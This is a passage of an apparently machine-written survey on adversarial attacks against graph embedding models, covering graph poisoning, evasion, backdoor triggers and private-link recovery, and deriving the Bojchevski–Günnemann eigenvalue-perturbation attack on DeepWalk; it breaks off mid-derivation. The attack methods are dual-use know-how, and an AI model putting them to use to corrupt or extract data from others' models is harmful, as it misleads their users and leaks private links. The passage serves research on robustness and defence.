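# Attacks on network embeddings with and without access to the model: graph poisoning and inference from data

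## Graph embeddings and the ways an attacker can reach them

Network representation learning is a branch of machine learning that turns each node of a graph into a short vector of numbers, called the node's embedding. This lets standard statistical methods work on graphs such as social networks, citation records and maps of protein interactions. Analysts use the embeddings to guess a blogger's interests, sort papers by subject, or predict which two people will become friends. An attacker may alter the graph so that the embeddings mislead the people who use them, or may change nothing and study the embeddings to learn things about the graph that its owner meant to keep private.

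A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Its adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column for each node, with $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and $A_{ij}=0$ otherwise. A node's degree is the number of edges that touch it, which equals the sum of its row in $A$. A community is a set of nodes with many edges among themselves and few to the rest of the graph.

Six nodes are enough to show all of this. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and a single edge between 3 and 4 bridges the two:

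$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&0&0&0\\1&0&1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0&1&1\\0&0&0&1&0&1\\0&0&0&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Nodes 3 and 4 have degree 3, and the other four have degree 2. The degrees add up to 14, twice the number of edges. Each triangle is a community.

The usual aim of an embedding is to give every node a vector with far fewer entries than the graph has nodes, and to place nodes that are similar in the graph close together (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019, *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*). A good embedding of the six-node graph puts nodes 1 and 2 in almost the same place, since swapping them would leave the graph unchanged. Node 3 lies near them, slightly towards the other triangle. Nodes 4, 5 and 6 mirror this arrangement some distance away.

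### DeepWalk, step by step

*DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) adapts SkipGram, a language-processing technique that adjusts each word's vector until it predicts the words that tend to appear nearby. Perozzi and colleagues observed that in short random walks on many networks, a few nodes appear very often and most appear rarely, much as words do in English text. So they treated walks as sentences and nodes as words.

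The procedure assigns each node a random vector, then starts a walk of fixed length from each node. At every step, the walk moves to one of the current node's neighbours with equal probability. On the six-node graph, one walk might run 1, 2, 3, 1, 3, 4, 6. A walk that starts at node 1 moves to node 3 with probability 1/2, then crosses the bridge to node 4 with probability 1/3, so it has a 1/6 chance of being at node 4 after two steps. It cannot reach nodes 5 or 6 that soon. In the long run, only one step in seven crosses the bridge, so most walks spend long stretches inside one triangle.

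Next a window slides along each walk. For the node $v$ at its centre, every node $u$ within $w$ places on either side counts as context, and the algorithm shifts the vectors slightly so as to raise the probability of $u$ given $v$. With $z_v$ for the vector of node $v$, a common form of that probability is

$$\Pr(u\mid v)=\frac{\exp(z_u\cdot z_v)}{\sum_{x}\exp(z_x\cdot z_v)}.$$

The dot product in the numerator grows as two vectors point in more similar directions, so training moves the vectors of nodes that often share a window closer together. The sum in the denominator runs over every node in the graph, which is too slow for a large network. DeepWalk avoids this sum by placing the nodes at the leaves of a binary tree and predicting a path down the tree, which takes time that grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes.

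In their main experiments, Perozzi and colleagues ran 80 walks from each node, with a window of 10 and vectors of 128 numbers, then fitted a logistic regression to the vectors of the nodes with known labels. On a network of 10,312 bloggers labelled by interest, the classifier scored 38.2 per cent on micro-F1 (a measure that penalises both missed and false labels) when it had labels for a fifth of the bloggers. A rival method based on community structure needed labels for nine tenths of them to do as well.

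The labels are not used until that last regression, so the vectors can be reused across tasks, and one corrupted set can spoil every task that uses it. Attacks are also harder to design because, as Bojchevski and Günnemann point out, an unsupervised method has no single end task to target. Random sampling adds to the difficulty, but under certain assumptions DeepWalk is equivalent to factorising a matrix computed from $A$, and an attacker can work with that matrix instead.

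### Three other ways to compute an embedding

*node2vec* (Grover and Leskovec, 2016) keeps nearly all of this method but makes each step of the walk depend on the previous node as well as the current one. After a move from node 1 to node 3, returning to 1 has weight $1/p$, moving to 2, which is also a neighbour of 1, has weight 1, and moving to 4, which is two steps from 1, has weight $1/q$. DeepWalk is the case $p=q=1$, where the walk crosses the bridge to 4 with probability one third. With $p$ still at 1, the probability is one fifth for $q=2$ and one half for $q=0.5$. On a network of characters from *Les Misérables*, a low $q$ produced clusters that followed the novel's subplots, while a high $q$ grouped characters by role, for instance those who connect one subplot with another. An embedding of the second kind would place nodes 3 and 4 close together because both are ends of a bridge,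 even though they belong to different communities. Grover and Leskovec tuned $p$ and $q$ on a tenth of the labelled data, so an attacker who knows only that the victim uses node2vec does not know which kind of similarity the vectors preserve.

Spectral embedding uses the graph's Laplacian matrix instead of walks. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) defines this matrix as $L=D-A$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. If each node $i$ gets a number $f_i$, then $f^{\top}Lf$ equals the sum of $(f_i-f_j)^2$ over all edges, so a small value means that linked nodes have similar numbers. The vectors that keep this sum small relative to their length are the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. On a connected graph, the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is constant, so it does not distinguish between nodes. On the six-node graph, the next eigenvector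 gives nodes 1 to 6 the values 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1 and −1 (up to scale and sign), which is the arrangement described above on a single line. Placing several eigenvectors side by side as columns gives a matrix whose row $i$ is a longer vector for node $i$.

A graph convolutional network (GCN) also uses what the analyst knows about each node, such as the words in a paper, and trains on the labels directly. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, compute each layer from the one before by

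$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\!\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right),\qquad \tilde A=A+I.$$

Here $H^{(0)}$ contains the node features, $\tilde D$ contains the node degrees after adding a link from each node to itself, $W^{(l)}$ contains learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. In effect, each layer blends a node's vector with its neighbours' vectors. For node 3, nodes 3 and 4 each have weight 1/4 in this blend, and nodes 1 and 2 each have weight about 0.29. Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers and trained them together on citation networks, using 20 labelled papers per subject. DeepWalk instead fits its vectors and its classifier separately.

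An attacker can change a GCN's output without retraining it, because a GCN stores weights and computes its output from whatever edges it receives. With the weights fixed, flipping an edge (adding an absent one or removing a present one) can change a two-layer GCN's output only for nodes within two steps of either end. DeepWalk stores the node vectors, so a new edge doesn't change them until someone retrains the model, when it can change any of them.

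### From the raw graph to a prediction

Every graph embedding method trains on a raw graph to produce a table of vectors or a trained network, which a classifier or link predictor then uses. An attacker may have access at any of these stages.

The raw graph is usually the most exposed, because members of the public write it. Bojchevski and Günnemann give the example of spammers creating fake followers. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, describe fraudsters who fake connections with customers of high credit standing to evade a fraud detector. Their review sorts the possible changes into edits to node features, added or deleted edges, and fake nodes. An attacker may be able to read the graph just by crawling a website, but editing it at will is harder, since spammers control their own accounts but not a friendship between two strangers. *Target-Aware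 Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) criticizes attacks that rewire existing edges on similar grounds, because they need permissions an outsider rarely has and large edits can set off alarms.

Training normally happens on the owner's machines. An intruder there could read the choice of method, its settings and the learned weights, and could also alter the system. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists labels, model parameters, source code and the random number generator among the possible targets. DeepWalk uses a random number generator at every step of every walk. NIST uses "model poisoning" for attacks by someone who controls the parameters and "data poisoning" for attacks by someone who inserts or modifies training samples.

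An attacker may also have access to the vectors. For example, an owner might give them to a business partner but withhold the list of who knows whom. The partner can read all the vectors and train any classifier on them. To predict links, Grover and Leskovec combined the vectors of two nodes into one, for example by multiplying them entry by entry. They removed half the edges from a Facebook graph of 4,039 users and 88,234 friendships, computed vectors from what remained, and tested how well the vectors distinguished the removed friendships from pairs of non-friends. The area under the curve, the chance that a true friendship ranks above a non-friendship, was 0.968 for both DeepWalk and node2vec.

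The last stage returns a label for a node or a score for a pair of nodes. Someone with query access can submit inputs and record the outputs, but can't see anything else.

Attackers use these footholds for different ends. NIST separates attacks that break a system's availability, attacks that violate its integrity by steering its predictions, and attacks that compromise privacy. On graphs, an untargeted attack tries to lower accuracy everywhere, while a targeted attack tries to change the result for a few chosen nodes. Both do harm by making the model's answers wrong, whereas a privacy attack does harm when the information it extracts is correct. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) also separates reconstructing a graph, or inferring its overall properties, from perturbations that degrade a model. The Facebook result shows why nobody should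 treat privacy as a milder version of the accuracy problem. Grover and Leskovec reported it as a success, which it is for a friend-recommendation service. If the friendships were secret, much the same calculation would be edge recovery, the inference of private links from released embeddings, and better embeddings may well make it easier.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

Attacks on accuracy come in two kinds, depending on when the attacker makes the change. In poisoning, the attacker changes the graph before training, and the victim model (the model trained or used on the attacked data) learns from the changed graph. In evasion, the model is already trained and stays fixed, and the attacker changes only its input.

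Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, cover both with one formula. In slightly simpler notation,

$$\max_{\hat A\in\Phi(A)}\ \mathcal L(\hat A,\theta^{*})\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal L(A',\theta).$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts, such as the weights of a GCN or the table of vectors in DeepWalk. On the right, the model's owner trains on a graph $A'$ and picks the $\theta$ with the lowest loss $\mathcal L$, which measures how badly the model fits. On the left, the attacker picks the changed graph $\hat A$ for which that $\theta$ performs as badly as possible. The attack is poisoning if $A'=\hat A$ and evasion if $A'$ is the clean graph $A$.

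The set $\Phi(A)$ contains the graphs that the attacker is allowed to produce. Most work defines it by a budget, such as at most $f$ edge flips. Bojchevski and Günnemann write $\lVert\hat A-A\rVert_0=2f$ for a budget used in full, because each flip changes two entries of the symmetric matrix. This measure is simple but rather crude, since it counts all flips equally. On the six-node graph, deleting the edge 1-2 and deleting the bridge 3-4 each take one flip. Deleting 1-2 leaves the two communities intact and joined, whereas after the bridge is deleted no walk leaves its triangle, node 3 becomes interchangeable with 1 and 2, and the vectors hold no information about how the two halves were connected. Sun and colleagues found no clear discussion in the literature of how much a change to a graph should count against the attacker, and they suggest that an attacker who wants to stay hidden might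 also have to preserve features such as the degree distribution.

Poisoning is the harder problem because, in principle, the attacker has to train a model on each candidate graph to measure the damage. The six-node graph has 15 pairs of nodes, hence 15 possible single flips and 105 pairs of flips. Cora, a standard test network of 2,708 scientific papers, has about 3.7 million single flips and nearly seven trillion pairs. Calculus is little help with methods based on random walks, because sampling a walk is not differentiable. Practical attacks therefore solve an approximation of the problem, and every approximation relies on some assumption about the learner.

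A high loss for an unsupervised embedding means that even the best available vectors describe the altered graph poorly. A classifier built on those vectors may still label most nodes correctly, so researchers have to run it to find out how many it mislabels.

Random damage is a poor guide to the effect of a deliberate attack. Grover and Leskovec tested node2vec on the blogger network by deleting random edges and, in a separate test, adding random false ones. Accuracy declined only gradually in both tests, and they concluded that the method is robust to noise. That is fair for noise from faulty sensors or incomplete records, but an attacker who solves even a rough version of the problem above chooses the edges that do the most damage.

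Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) tested whether retraining on a poisoned graph lets a model recover, as part of the more than 453,000 experiments in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. They picked 50 nodes that a GCN had classified correctly, including nodes with high and low degrees and with confident and uncertain predictions. For each node, they let an attack make a single change, then checked the prediction before and after retraining the GCN on the changed graph. With Nettack, an attack that ranks candidate changes using a simplified GCN, the misclassification rate on the citation network Cora was 29.6 per cent without retraining and 33.5 per cent with it. On CiteSeer, another citation network, it rose from 28.1 to 36.4 per cent. Retraining therefore did not undo the harm, but some of the increase may be unrelated to the attack, since a fresh training run can by itself misclassify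 a node that the earlier model had only just got right.

### How much the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has full access to the data, the labels and the model's parameters. A grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the parameters, and can use the data and labels to train a surrogate model. The surrogate stands in for the unknown victim model while the attacker searches for harmful changes. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the labels. Ngo and colleagues define the terms this way, and Jin and colleagues use similar definitions.

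Sources define "black-box" and "grey-box" differently. In Jin and colleagues' scheme, a black-box attacker may read the entire adjacency matrix and every node feature, and may also query the model. Sun and colleagues allow a black-box attacker only queries on some samples, and infer that such an attacker generally cannot poison anything. For NIST, a black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system. Ngo and colleagues classify an attack that uses a surrogate as grey-box, whereas *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* classifies it as "transfer-based black-box", where transfer means that a change designed for one model also harms another.

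Bojchevski and Günnemann assume an attacker with full knowledge of the data and the model, reasoning that a test of vulnerability should cover the worst case, yet Jin and colleagues' table of representative attacks lists their attack as black-box. A likely reason is that the attack needs no labels or trained parameters. But unsupervised embeddings don't use labels anyway, and the attack derives its loss from the known workings of DeepWalk. "Black-box" can thus describe an attacker who knows the whole graph and the exact training method. It is safer to check separately whether the attacker has access to the edges, the features, the labels, the method, its settings, the learned parameters and the outputs. Sun and colleagues also divide attacks by whether the attacker targets a particular model or has only the data to work on.

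## How the survey literature separates attacks on a model from attacks on data

Sun and colleagues first posted their survey in 2018 and revised it until 2022, by which time it covered more than 100 papers. In a short passage on attackers' objectives, they observe that every adversarial attack modifies data, but that attackers must still choose a target. A model-objective attack targets a particular model, by any method, before or after training. They write that a data-objective attack, which targets no specific model, happens when the attacker has access to the data but lacks enough information about the model. They put most published attacks in the model-objective class.

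The distinction between attacks on a model and attacks on data matters to a company that publishes its graph but keeps its embedding method secret. If an attacker can do serious harm with the data alone, the secrecy gives the company very little protection.

### Attacks on a particular model

Sun and colleagues split model-objective attacks by whether they use the model's gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to one entry of the adjacency matrix, $\partial\mathcal L/\partial A_{ij}$, is the rate at which the loss would rise if that entry could increase smoothly. Real edges are either present or absent, so the attacker can't simply follow the gradient. Chen, Li and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph* (2020) that attackers often change the entry with the largest absolute gradient instead. Adding a missing edge should raise the loss if the gradient is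 large and positive, and so should deleting an existing edge if the gradient is large and negative. Jin and colleagues describe an attack, FGA, that repeats this step greedily with gradients from a GCN. Sun and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks the simplest and most effective kind, and they include in this group attackers who can only estimate the gradient.

Attackers can also search without gradients. In reinforcement learning, a program makes a sequence of changes to the graph and learns from a reward which sequences do the most harm. RL-S2V, by Dai and colleagues (2018), is one such attack, and *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (2024), a survey of threats to graph models, lists it as black-box evasion. Other attackers train a generative model to produce the altered data. Chen and colleagues add genetic algorithms, which keep the altered graphs that cause the most errors and build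 new candidates from them. Because the reward and the error count both come from running a model, either the target or a surrogate, an attack without gradients may depend on the learner as heavily as one with them.

In this passage, Sun and colleagues cite a 2018 poisoning attack on unsupervised node embeddings as an example of reinforcement learning. This is probably a mistake, because their own table of attacks lists its strategy as projected gradient descent, and Chen and colleagues also list it as gradient-based. Sun and colleagues may have meant the next entry in the bibliography, which does use reinforcement learning and whose first author is also called Sun.

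### Attacks on the data

Data-objective attacks come in two settings, "model poisoning" and "statistic information". Under model poisoning, Sun and colleagues argue that unsupervised analysis can extract useful information from the data without any knowledge of the training approach, and that even a small perturbation can make "general training approaches cease to work". They cite nothing for the claim about perturbations. The only papers cited under the heading are two from 2020 on backdoors, by Xi and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. A backdoor is a pattern planted in training data that makes the model err only when the pattern appears. Backdoors are poor evidence for the claim, because their designers want the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs.

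In the "statistic information" category, the attacker uses statistics of the graph or simulations on it. In Sun and colleagues' example, the attacker studies the graph's structure and changes a few edges between communities, so that anyone who counts the communities gets the wrong number. Sun and colleagues gave no source for their example in an earlier version of the survey, but in the final version they cite Waniek and colleagues (2018), who showed how people and groups can hide in a social network. For the category as a whole, they add two papers on manipulating the similarity scores used in link prediction.

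Suppose, for example, that an attacker notices the two triangles in the six-node graph, deletes the edges 1-2 and 5-6, and adds the edges 1-5 and 2-6. Every node keeps its degree, so the graph still has seven edges. Before the change, the spectral embedding placed nodes 1, 2 and 3 at one end of a line and nodes 4, 5 and 6 at the other. Afterwards, nodes 1 and 5 get the value 1, nodes 3 and 4 get 0, and nodes 2 and 6 get −1 (again up to scale and sign). Anyone who uses these values to look for communities will now find the wrong ones.

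This attacker never looked at a model, but the attack still assumes that the learner groups nodes by who links to whom. A learner that described each node only by its degree would produce exactly the same vectors as before. (Four flips are also a heavy budget for a graph with seven edges, so the example is no guide to the cost of a real attack.)

Sun and colleagues use "statistic information" in describing attackers who use graph statistics to choose edits, or whose edits make those statistics wrong. They write of "capturing" valuable statistical information, which might suggest that the attacker extracts secrets from the data, but in all the works they cite here, someone hides, removes or rewires edges. In Waniek and colleagues' case, that person may be an ordinary member of the network who wants some privacy.

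Recovering private links from released embeddings belongs to the literature on privacy, which is separate from the literature on graph poisoning and in which the attacker changes nothing. The two are easy to confuse because the attacker in both often has no access to the model, though this is not always true. *Beyond Homophily* (2026) studies how to reconstruct a hidden graph when the attacker may have node features, labels, hidden-layer vectors or final outputs, and the attack involves rerunning the same model on a guessed graph.

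Sun and colleagues don't apply this distinction consistently. Their overview of attacks on graph neural networks includes *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks*, by He and colleagues, which describes the type of attack that *GRID* (2025) later set out to prevent. But their formal definition of an attack requires the attacker to modify the graph and make the model perform much worse, and an attacker who steals a link does neither. *Graph neural networks*, a survey of how privacy and security are related, takes the more natural view that they are two subjects with connections worth studying.

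### Problems with the division

"Model-objective" describes the attacker's aim, while "data-objective" also describes the attacker's knowledge. Because aim and knowledge can vary independently, some attackers don't fit neatly into either class. For example, a fraudster may want to fool a particular bank's detector without knowing how it works, and a researcher who knows every detail of DeepWalk may look for edits that damage many methods at once.

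What the attacker knows is not enough to distinguish data-objective attacks from model-objective ones. In *Everything Perturbed All at Once* (2023), the attacker knows all of the training data and nothing about the specifics of the model, which is very nearly Sun and colleagues' condition for a data-objective attack. The attacker then trains a surrogate model on the clean graph, uses it to predict labels for the unlabelled nodes, and looks for the edge changes that most increase the error. Researchers would normally call this a gradient-based attack through a surrogate, and Sun and colleagues would presumably classify it as model-objective.

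The name "model poisoning" is also confusing. Elsewhere in the survey, "poisoning" refers to the stage of an attack, as opposed to evasion. Sun and colleagues say that most existing attacks are poisoning attacks and that most are model-objective, so many poisoning attacks fall outside what they call model poisoning, including Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack on DeepWalk. The name also conflicts with NIST's use of "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. "Poisoning" alone is a better term, whatever the attacker knows.

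Backdoor attacks do not fit well in the data-objective class. In their later summary, Sun and colleagues discuss backdoors among attacks on graph neural networks and say that the attacker modifies the labels of training examples that contain the trigger. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Graph Neural Backdoors in Vehicular Networks*, likewise describe an attacker who embeds specially designed triggers in training samples. Such an attacker must be able to change the training data, not just read it, and must later present the trigger to the trained model. The phrase "access to the data" covers both reading and changing it, so it is little help in judging how realistic an attack is.

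A more serious gap is that Sun and colleagues' scale of white-, grey- and black-box knowledge has no proper term for an attacker who never interacts with the model. Their black-box attacker can query the model but generally can't poison it, so the label doesn't fit their data-objective attacker, who can poison the data but doesn't need to be able to query anything.

An attacker who can query the model can try a change, look at the output and discard the change if it had no effect. *JANUS* (2025), which proposes an attack that injects fake nodes, describes query feedback as usually the only thing a black-box attacker can rely on. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) treats query-only access as the relaxed case, since most attacks need full or partial knowledge of the model. An attacker without queries gets no feedback, so they have to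 decide in advance which edits will do harm, which requires some theory of how the learner behaves.

Chen and colleagues come close to naming this attacker when they mention the "no-box attack", in which the attacker builds a surrogate from a limited understanding of the target and hopes that the results carry over. They don't give it its own category because they consider it a kind of grey-box or black-box attack. A separate category seems useful, though, because whether the attacker gets any feedback probably matters more than exactly how much the attacker knows about the model.

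### What other classifications kept

Jin and colleagues classify attacks by stage, type of change, goal, attacker's knowledge and victim model. They have no class for attacks whose objective is the data. In their scheme, an attacker with only the data would be grey-box or black-box, depending mainly on whether the data include training labels. Their list of victim models is more useful for embeddings because it separates graph neural networks from other learners, such as DeepWalk and LINE (both compute node embeddings), knowledge graph embeddings, and older methods that spread known labels through a graph. Readers can therefore see which family of learners each attack has harmed.

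Chen and colleagues say they took most of their categories from Sun and colleagues and extended them, but they dropped the split between model and data objectives. They kept the contrast between gradient-based and non-gradient-based attacks, though they moved it to a separate heading for algorithms, which applies to any attack. They also separated knowledge of the model from knowledge of the dataset, which they grade as perfect, moderate or minimal. An attacker may have the whole graph but know nothing about the model, or know the model but see only some of the edges.

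They summarise all of this in one expression,

$$\mathcal K=(\mathcal D,f,\theta),$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the attacker's knowledge of the dataset, $f$ is the training algorithm and $\theta$ is the set of learned parameters. A white-box attacker with perfect knowledge has all three. An attacker with a surrogate has $(\mathcal D_{\text{train}},\hat f,\hat\theta)$, where the hats mark the surrogate's algorithm and parameters. Sun and colleagues' data-objective attacker has $\mathcal D$ and neither of the others. Writing it this way makes the difficulty obvious: to choose harmful edits, the attacker has to put something in the place of $f$, even if it is only a hunch that linked nodes end up with similar vectors. In the final version of their survey, Sun and colleagues describe their taxonomies as clearer than those of Chen and colleagues. On this point the reverse seems true.

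Papers classify Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack in very different ways. Sun and colleagues cite it as a gradient-based attack on a model, while Jin and colleagues list it as black-box. Chen and colleagues describe it as an attack on node embeddings that uses random walks as a surrogate. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) classifies it by its mathematics, as a pioneering use of eigenvalue perturbation theory against DeepWalk. All four descriptions are defensible, but only the two that mention random walks or DeepWalk identify the learners the attack was built for.

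Few later works seem to have adopted the distinction between model and data objectives. Ngo and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's capacity, knowledge and target. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) classifies them by the attacker's operation, goal and stage. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) uses two broad classes, evasion and poisoning, and puts backdoors under poisoning. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* uses the same two classes. None of these overviews has a class for data objectives. However, they are short passages in research papers rather than full surveys, so they reflect what researchers find convenient more than what a careful taxonomist would choose.

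Work on graph learning as a cloud service separates threats to the model from threats to the data according to what the attacker steals. An attacker threatens the model by copying its functionality through queries, and the data by extracting sensitive information about the training graph.

The recent category closest to "statistic information" is probably "topological-heuristic" attacks, a term used in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*. These attacks are guided by the shape of the graph, for instance by a node voting matrix derived from the topology or by the positions of nodes in small recurring subgraphs. The paper calls this a limited body of work. The label usefully describes where the attacker's guidance comes from without implying that the attacker knows nothing about the model.

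### Comparing attacks by what they assume

A fairer comparison separates the data the attacker sees from what the attack assumes about the model. Among the attacks listed below, GF-Attack, by Chang and colleagues, uses graph signal processing, which treats values on the nodes as a signal and an embedding method as a filter on it. DICE is the heuristic from Waniek and colleagues' work on hiding in social networks. *Deepwalking Backwards* (2021), by Chanpuriya and colleagues, reconstructs graphs from embeddings. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a broad survey of AI security, cites it among work on many other threats.

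| Attack | Data the attacker sees | What the attack assumes about the model | When it happens | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | Edges, features and training labels | It behaves like a simplified GCN | Before or after training | Wrong labels for chosen nodes |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | All the edges | It is DeepWalk or something close to it | Before training | Worse embeddings, and wrong labels or links |
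| GF-Attack | Edges and features | It acts as a filter on the graph | After training | Wrong labels for chosen nodes |
| RL-S2V | The graph and the answers to queries | It will answer queries | After training | Wrong labels for chosen nodes or graphs |
| DICE | Edges and community membership | It groups densely linked nodes | Before the analysis | A community becomes harder to find |
| Zhang and colleagues' backdoor | Some training graphs and their labels | It will learn to associate the trigger with a label | Before training, then again when the trigger appears | Wrong labels for graphs with the trigger |
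| *Deepwalking Backwards* | Released embeddings | The owner used a DeepWalk-style method | After release | Private links leak |
| *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* | Model outputs, sometimes with features or known edges | Linked nodes tend to get similar outputs | After training | Private links leak |

Every attack on this list assumes something about the model. RL-S2V comes closest to assuming nothing, but it relies on queries, which a cautious owner can limit or refuse. DICE uses neither queries nor a surrogate, and it has the strongest claim of the eight to being called a data-objective attack. However, it works only on learners that are sensitive to how densely nodes link to one another.

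The most useful question about any of these attacks is therefore what it assumes about the learner. An attack may assume an exact training method, a family of methods, a surrogate that resembles the victim model, or only a broad tendency, such as placing linked nodes close together. An attack with weaker assumptions can affect more models, but the attacker has less information for choosing edits, so the harm to any one model may well be smaller.

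One way to test a claim that an attack is model-free is to run it against a learner that violates the assumption the attack is suspected of making. In the six-node example, the edge swap failed against a learner that used only node degrees. No edge flip can affect a learner that ignores edges, so an attack that changes only edges has to assume at least that the victim uses them.

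## Poisoning when the embedding method is known

An attacker who knows that the victim uses DeepWalk can estimate the embedding it will produce from a changed graph. Bojchevski and Günnemann showed how to do this in 2019, assuming that the attacker has the whole graph and knows the method and its settings. Their attack is a clear example of what Sun, Dou and colleagues call a model-objective attack. Later attacks do more damage to newer kinds of embedding, but many of them start from the same idea of maximizing the embedding's own loss.

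DeepWalk's sampling step prevents an attacker from finding harmful edges in the natural way, by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to each entry of the adjacency matrix. Suppose the attacker could add the edge 1-6 to the six-node graph with a weight of 0.01. A sampled walk that reaches node 1 either steps to node 6 or doesn't, so the list of walks either stays the same or jumps to a different list. Because the walks don't change smoothly with the edge's weight, there is no gradient to follow.

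### DeepWalk as matrix factorisation

The way round this came from Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, who worked out what the sampled walks converge to. They studied DeepWalk trained with negative sampling, a shortcut that compares each pair of nodes seen together in a window with $b$ randomly drawn pairs. Earlier work on word vectors had shown that this kind of training implicitly factorises a matrix whose entry for nodes $v$ and $u$ is

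$$\log\frac{\#(v,u)\,|\mathcal D|}{\#(v)\,\#(u)}-\log b.$$

Here $\#(v,u)$ is the number of times $v$ and $u$ share a window, $\#(v)$ and $\#(u)$ are the numbers of pairs containing $v$ and $u$, and $|\mathcal D|$ is the total number of pairs. The fraction compares how often two nodes occur together with how often they would by chance.

As the walks get longer, these counts settle down. A long walk spends a share $d_v/\mathrm{vol}(A)$ of its time at node $v$, where $d_v$ is the node's degree and $\mathrm{vol}(A)$ is the sum of all degrees. With $P=D^{-1}A$, the matrix of step probabilities, the walk is at $u$ exactly $r$ steps later with probability $(P^r)_{vu}$. Averaging over a window of $T$ steps and dividing by the chance rate gives

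$$M=\frac{\mathrm{vol}(A)}{T\,b}\left(\sum_{r=1}^{T}P^{r}\right)D^{-1},$$

and DeepWalk factorises the logarithm of $M$, taken entry by entry. On the six-node graph with $T=2$ and $b=1$, the entry for nodes 1 and 2 is 2.33 and the entry for nodes 1 and 4 is 0.39. Nodes 1 and 2 therefore share a window more than twice as often as chance would have it, and nodes 1 and 4 less than half as often. Pairs more than $T$ steps apart have an entry of zero, which has no logarithm, so Bojchevski and Günnemann replace every entry below 1 with 1 and factorise $\hat M=\log(\max(M,1))$.

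The result holds for infinitely long walks on an undirected, connected graph that is not bipartite (a bipartite graph's nodes split into two sets, with edges only between the sets). It also assumes vectors long enough for training to set each dot product independently. Perozzi and colleagues' original program used short walks, and a binary tree instead of negative sampling, so the matrix represents an idealised DeepWalk. However, the attack built on the matrix also harmed vectors trained on real sampled walks.

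Qiu and colleagues derived similar matrices for other methods. LINE is the case $T=1$, and node2vec has a more complicated matrix that depends on the last two nodes of the walk.

Once the problem is a factorisation, the best embedding has a known formula. Singular value decomposition writes $\hat M$ as a sum of simple matrices, each weighted by a singular value $\sigma_p$, and the sum of the $K$ with the largest weights is the closest matrix of rank $K$. An embedding with $K$ numbers per node can do no better than that. The error left over is

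$$\mathcal L(A)=\left(\sum_{p=K+1}^{|V|}\sigma_p^2\right)^{1/2},$$

which depends only on the singular values that the embedding discards. The attacker can thus skip both the walks and the training, and look for the flips that make the discarded part as large as possible. In effect, the attacker tries to produce a graph that does not fit into $K$ dimensions.

### The effect of one flip

Computing a fresh decomposition for each of Cora's nearly four million possible flips would still take far too long. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore estimate how the decomposition changes. They first leave out the logarithm, because no available tool links the singular values of $\hat M$ to those of $M$. What remains depends on the solutions of

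$$Au=\lambda Du,$$

called a generalised eigenvalue problem because $D$ stands where an ordinary one has the identity matrix. Each solution consists of a number $\lambda$ and a vector $u$ with one entry per node.

Suppose the attacker flips the pair $i,j$. Let $\Delta w$ be $+1$ if this adds an edge and $-1$ if it removes one. The adjacency matrix changes by $\Delta A$, which has $\Delta w$ in the two entries for the pair, and the degree matrix changes by $\Delta D$, which has $\Delta w$ in the diagonal entries for $i$ and $j$. The new solution satisfies

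$$(A+\Delta A)(u+\Delta u)=(\lambda+\Delta\lambda)(D+\Delta D)(u+\Delta u).$$

Multiplying this out, subtracting the original equation and dropping every product of two changes leaves

$$\Delta A\,u+A\,\Delta u\approx\lambda D\,\Delta u+\lambda\,\Delta D\,u+\Delta\lambda\,Du.$$

Now multiply on the left by $u^{\top}$. Since $A$ and $D$ are symmetric, $u^{\top}A=\lambda u^{\top}D$, and the two terms with $\Delta u$ cancel. That is the useful step, because the attacker no longer needs to know how the eigenvector moves:

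$$\Delta\lambda\approx\frac{u^{\top}(\Delta A-\lambda\,\Delta D)\,u}{u^{\top}Du}.$$

Only four entries of the two change matrices are non-zero. If the eigenvector is scaled so that $u^{\top}Du=1$, the estimate becomes

$$\Delta\lambda\approx\Delta w\left(2u_iu_j-\lambda\,(u_i^2+u_j^2)\right).$$

Bojchevski and Günnemann give this short form without mentioning the scaling. *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GF-Attack, uses the same estimate with the denominator written out. The short form gives wrong values if the eigenvectors are scaled to length 1, as many software libraries return them.

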